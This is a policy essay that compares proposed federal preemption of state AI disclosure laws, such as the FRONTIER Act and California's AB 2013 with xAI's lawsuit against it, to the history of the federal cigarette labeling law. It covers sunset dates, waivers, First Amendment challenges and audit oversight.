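If Congress wants a broader power, it should say so plainly. Bullock notes that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which a company could quote in court. Congress could also require each rule to state which parts should survive if a judge strikes down the rest. The FDA's failure to do this in 2020 helped cigarette companies keep all eleven warnings off their packs.

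The sponsors avoided the worst mistake of the 2009 tobacco law by giving the framework requirement its own deadline, so a lawsuit over the agency's detailed rules would not automatically delay the first frameworks. But the bar on state laws would take effect immediately, a year before those frameworks were due.

Congress could instead suspend state requirements only while a matching federal duty is in force. Companies would dislike having to prepare for state rules that might return, but they would also have less reason to delay the federal duty. Each time cigarette companies delayed a new warning, they kept the old one, and states could not require a different one. An AI developer that persuaded a court to block the federal duty would have to meet California's again. Of the five alternatives, this one probably offers the most protection for the least burden.

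**Reports.** Congress used a stronger procedure to close surplus military bases after the Cold War. An independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them. A similar law could put the agency's proposed definitions into effect after, say, 90 days unless Congress rejected them.

Under that approach, the law would be updated if Congress did nothing, whereas the Labeling Act stayed the same until Congress amended it. The drawback is that elected members would give up some control over which companies the government regulates. A later Congress could also repeal the procedure. A weaker version could require a vote, but each chamber can usually waive its own rules, so it could skip the vote.

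**End dates.** The cigarette companies negotiated in 1969 partly because the federal preemption that protected them was about to expire. An end date would give AI developers a similar reason to negotiate, but it would also reduce the certainty that is much of what they want from preemption. Even the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which backed the cigarette companies in the Fifth Circuit, describes the June draft's three-year limit as a compromise on the timeline of preemption.

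In the June draft, the bar on state rules and the disclosure duties both expire. If only the bar expired, the companies would have more to lose, and they could reasonably object that they were accepting permanent duties in return for temporary protection. A deadline also doesn't guarantee a better law. In 1969 Congress strengthened the cigarette warning, but it also made the bar on state advertising rules broader and permanent.

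### Who decides that a state law is more protective

Trahan's November proposal would avoid many of these problems by making the federal standard a minimum rather than a limit on what states can require. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, recommends the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. For car emissions, though, the Act gives states less freedom. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but allowed California to seek a waiver. Car makers found that they could manage two standards but not more.

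The Environmental Protection Agency decides whether California gets its waiver. It withdrew part of a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, after the presidency changed hands. In 2025 Congress canceled several more. A similar system for AI would put technical experts in charge of comparing state and federal rules, but it would let a hostile administration block the states.

Courts could decide instead. They are less exposed to elections, but they are slow, and companies can choose where to sue.

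Congress could avoid the comparison by preempting a state law only when a company cannot obey both it and the federal law. That rule would be simpler to apply and would leave states the most freedom, but companies would get almost none of the uniformity they want, since they can usually comply with several disclosure rules at once.

### Compelled-speech challenges to AI disclosure

The First Amendment limits states as well as Congress, so courts might strike down a state's disclosure law even without federal preemption. In that case, preemption harms the public less than it seems to.

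The main court test so far concerns California's AB 2013, which has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued before the law took effect, and on March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes him as saying that the summaries give people "information necessary to determine whether they will use" a model. He therefore treated them as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech.

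However, Bernal did not give California the lenient *Zauderer* test. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that he was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but thought the case too different from the misleading advertisements for which the Supreme Court had created the test. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead. It was too early to tell whether AB 2013 went further than necessary, and he warned that xAI might still win.

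The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. It had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). MLex, a legal news service, calls the case the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. The nearest precedents involve other products.

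| What companies had to disclose | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed federal radiation guidelines | The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2019 under *Zauderer* |
| How social media companies handle hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects | The Ninth Circuit blocked the law in 2024 under strict scrutiny |
| What risks online services pose to children, and how companies reduce them | The Ninth Circuit blocked the law under strict scrutiny |
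| That acrylamide or glyphosate may cause cancer | Courts struck down the warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk |

Sokhansanj and Arnold see a rough pattern in such cases. Judges are more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with those that make a company criticize its product or adopt the government's opinion.

Frontier AI frameworks fall somewhere between the two. Like the reports on risks to children, they require a company to identify dangers and describe how it reduces them. Experts disagree far more about catastrophic AI risk than about smoking and lung cancer, so a fixed warning that a model could kill thousands of people would be hard to defend. But the FRONTIER Act mostly requires a developer to describe its own methods, and it does not require such a warning. In the 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies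 to disclose their existing policies.

A duty to publish procedures and report specific incidents therefore looks fairly safe, and safer than a duty to publish conclusions about how dangerous a model is. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect those facts to products that people use. A law that followed this advice would not require a company to publish its own judgment of the danger, which may be the most useful thing it could disclose.

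Trade secrets are another possible ground for a challenge. MLex reports that xAI compares its training data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of AB 2013 compare the required summary to an ingredients label. Massachusetts lost a similar argument over cigarette ingredients in 2002, but its law could have led to the publication of each brand's complete recipe. AB 2013 requires only summaries, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies black out trade secrets in public documents if they send the government a full copy. That is closer to the Texas ingredient law, which the cigarette companies never challenged.

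A broad victory for xAI could also endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that such an outcome was unlikely but would do great damage.

Trump's December 2025 order puts the federal government in an awkward position on mandatory AI disclosure. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order directed the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws whose disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The First Amendment also limits the federal government, so a federal standard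 could not require a report that the amendment bars California from requiring.

Preemption could still make a First Amendment defeat worse. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether the bar on states would survive if a court struck down the federal duties, so a judge would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted the bar on its own. If the bar survived, states could not try a narrower requirement that might satisfy the Constitution, and the public would have neither a federal report nor a state one.

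### Where the comparison fits badly

Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, have used tobacco as a warning about preempting technology laws. The ACLU's example is indoor smoking, where tobacco companies sought weak state laws that stopped cities from adopting stricter ones. This is useful evidence about why an industry wants a ceiling on regulation, but it has less to do with disclosure. Some states also later repealed these limits on cities, while only Congress could remove the single national ceiling on pack labels.

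A cigarette company prints warnings written by the government, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must review that framework every year and publish its reasons for any major change within 30 days, so the text would not stay fixed the way the 1984 warnings did.

The list of models and incidents that companies must write about could still become fixed. Companies that choose their own wording can also write very little. Bullock describes xAI's framework under California's law as "barebones", with only a general account of how the company reduces risk. The federal bill's minimum standards could correct this if they are enforceable.

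Cigarette labels and AI frameworks also have different readers. A smoker glances at a pack for a second or two, while regulators, researchers and journalists may study an AI framework for days. Evidence that smokers stop noticing old labels is therefore almost no help in predicting whether AI reports would work, and it can't show that updating those reports would prevent harm.

The FTC could not change the wording of the 1984 warnings, but the new Under Secretary could set minimum standards for frameworks and license the organizations that assess the largest companies. Bullock considers this kind of authority the most valuable part of the federal approach. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could write detailed rules against such conflicts of interest, while Illinois has much less capacity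 to supervise a technical program for companies based elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to treating the FRONTIER Act as another Labeling Act, and food labels make it stronger. Around 1990, food companies faced a growing number of state labeling proposals and asked Congress for one national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. The federal standard did not keep the nutrition label from changing, because the FDA could revise it under its own authority. The agency required it to list trans fat in 2003 and added sugars in 2016.

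The cigarette record shows that an agency also needs clear authority and the means to use it. The FDA has had some power over cigarette packs since 2009 but has not gotten a new warning onto them. The new AI office might start weaker than the FDA. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the office's head without the Senate confirmation that other Commerce under secretaries need, and that the bill drops the June draft's special authority to pay technical experts more.

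Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest in model development. Developers spend heavily to build a model once and then sell much the same product everywhere, so the burden of fifty sets of rules could outweigh the benefits of local choice. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest transparency as a sensible place for Congress to start, but also see value in letting states experiment for a while.

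Uniform rules matter less for a published document than for a cigarette pack, because a developer can add a page to its website or follow the strictest state's rules. The case for a single rule is stronger for audits, since two states could require different auditors to repeat the same expensive work. Congress could reasonably set one national method for audits while letting states require further disclosure.

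Fu and Phillips-Robins also show that Congress has often revised the balance between state and federal power as a technology developed. It created a national aviation regulator in 1958, then cut back federal airline regulation in 1978 and barred states from replacing it with their own rules. It authorized federal car emissions rules in 1965 and revisited the subject two years later. On this view, Congress doesn't have to get an AI law right the first time.

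Some of these examples show only that Congress can move quickly when an industry wants relief. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when President Obama signed a much weaker national standard. Congress was similarly quick to help the cigarette companies in 1965. Replacing a cigarette warning that was too weak took far longer, because the companies were content with it. Bullock notes that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he fears that a broad federal bar on state laws would likewise lock in a 2026 framework after the risks had outgrown it.

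Accidents can overcome that resistance. Fatal air crashes led to the 1958 aviation law, and Congress expanded federal control of medical devices in 1976 partly because of well-known accidents. Smoking killed people gradually and never produced a single event that forced Congress to act. An AI disaster might force Congress to act within weeks, which is a reason to expect an AI disclosure law to be revised faster than the cigarette labeling law was. But that revision would come after the kind of disaster the disclosure law was supposed to help prevent.
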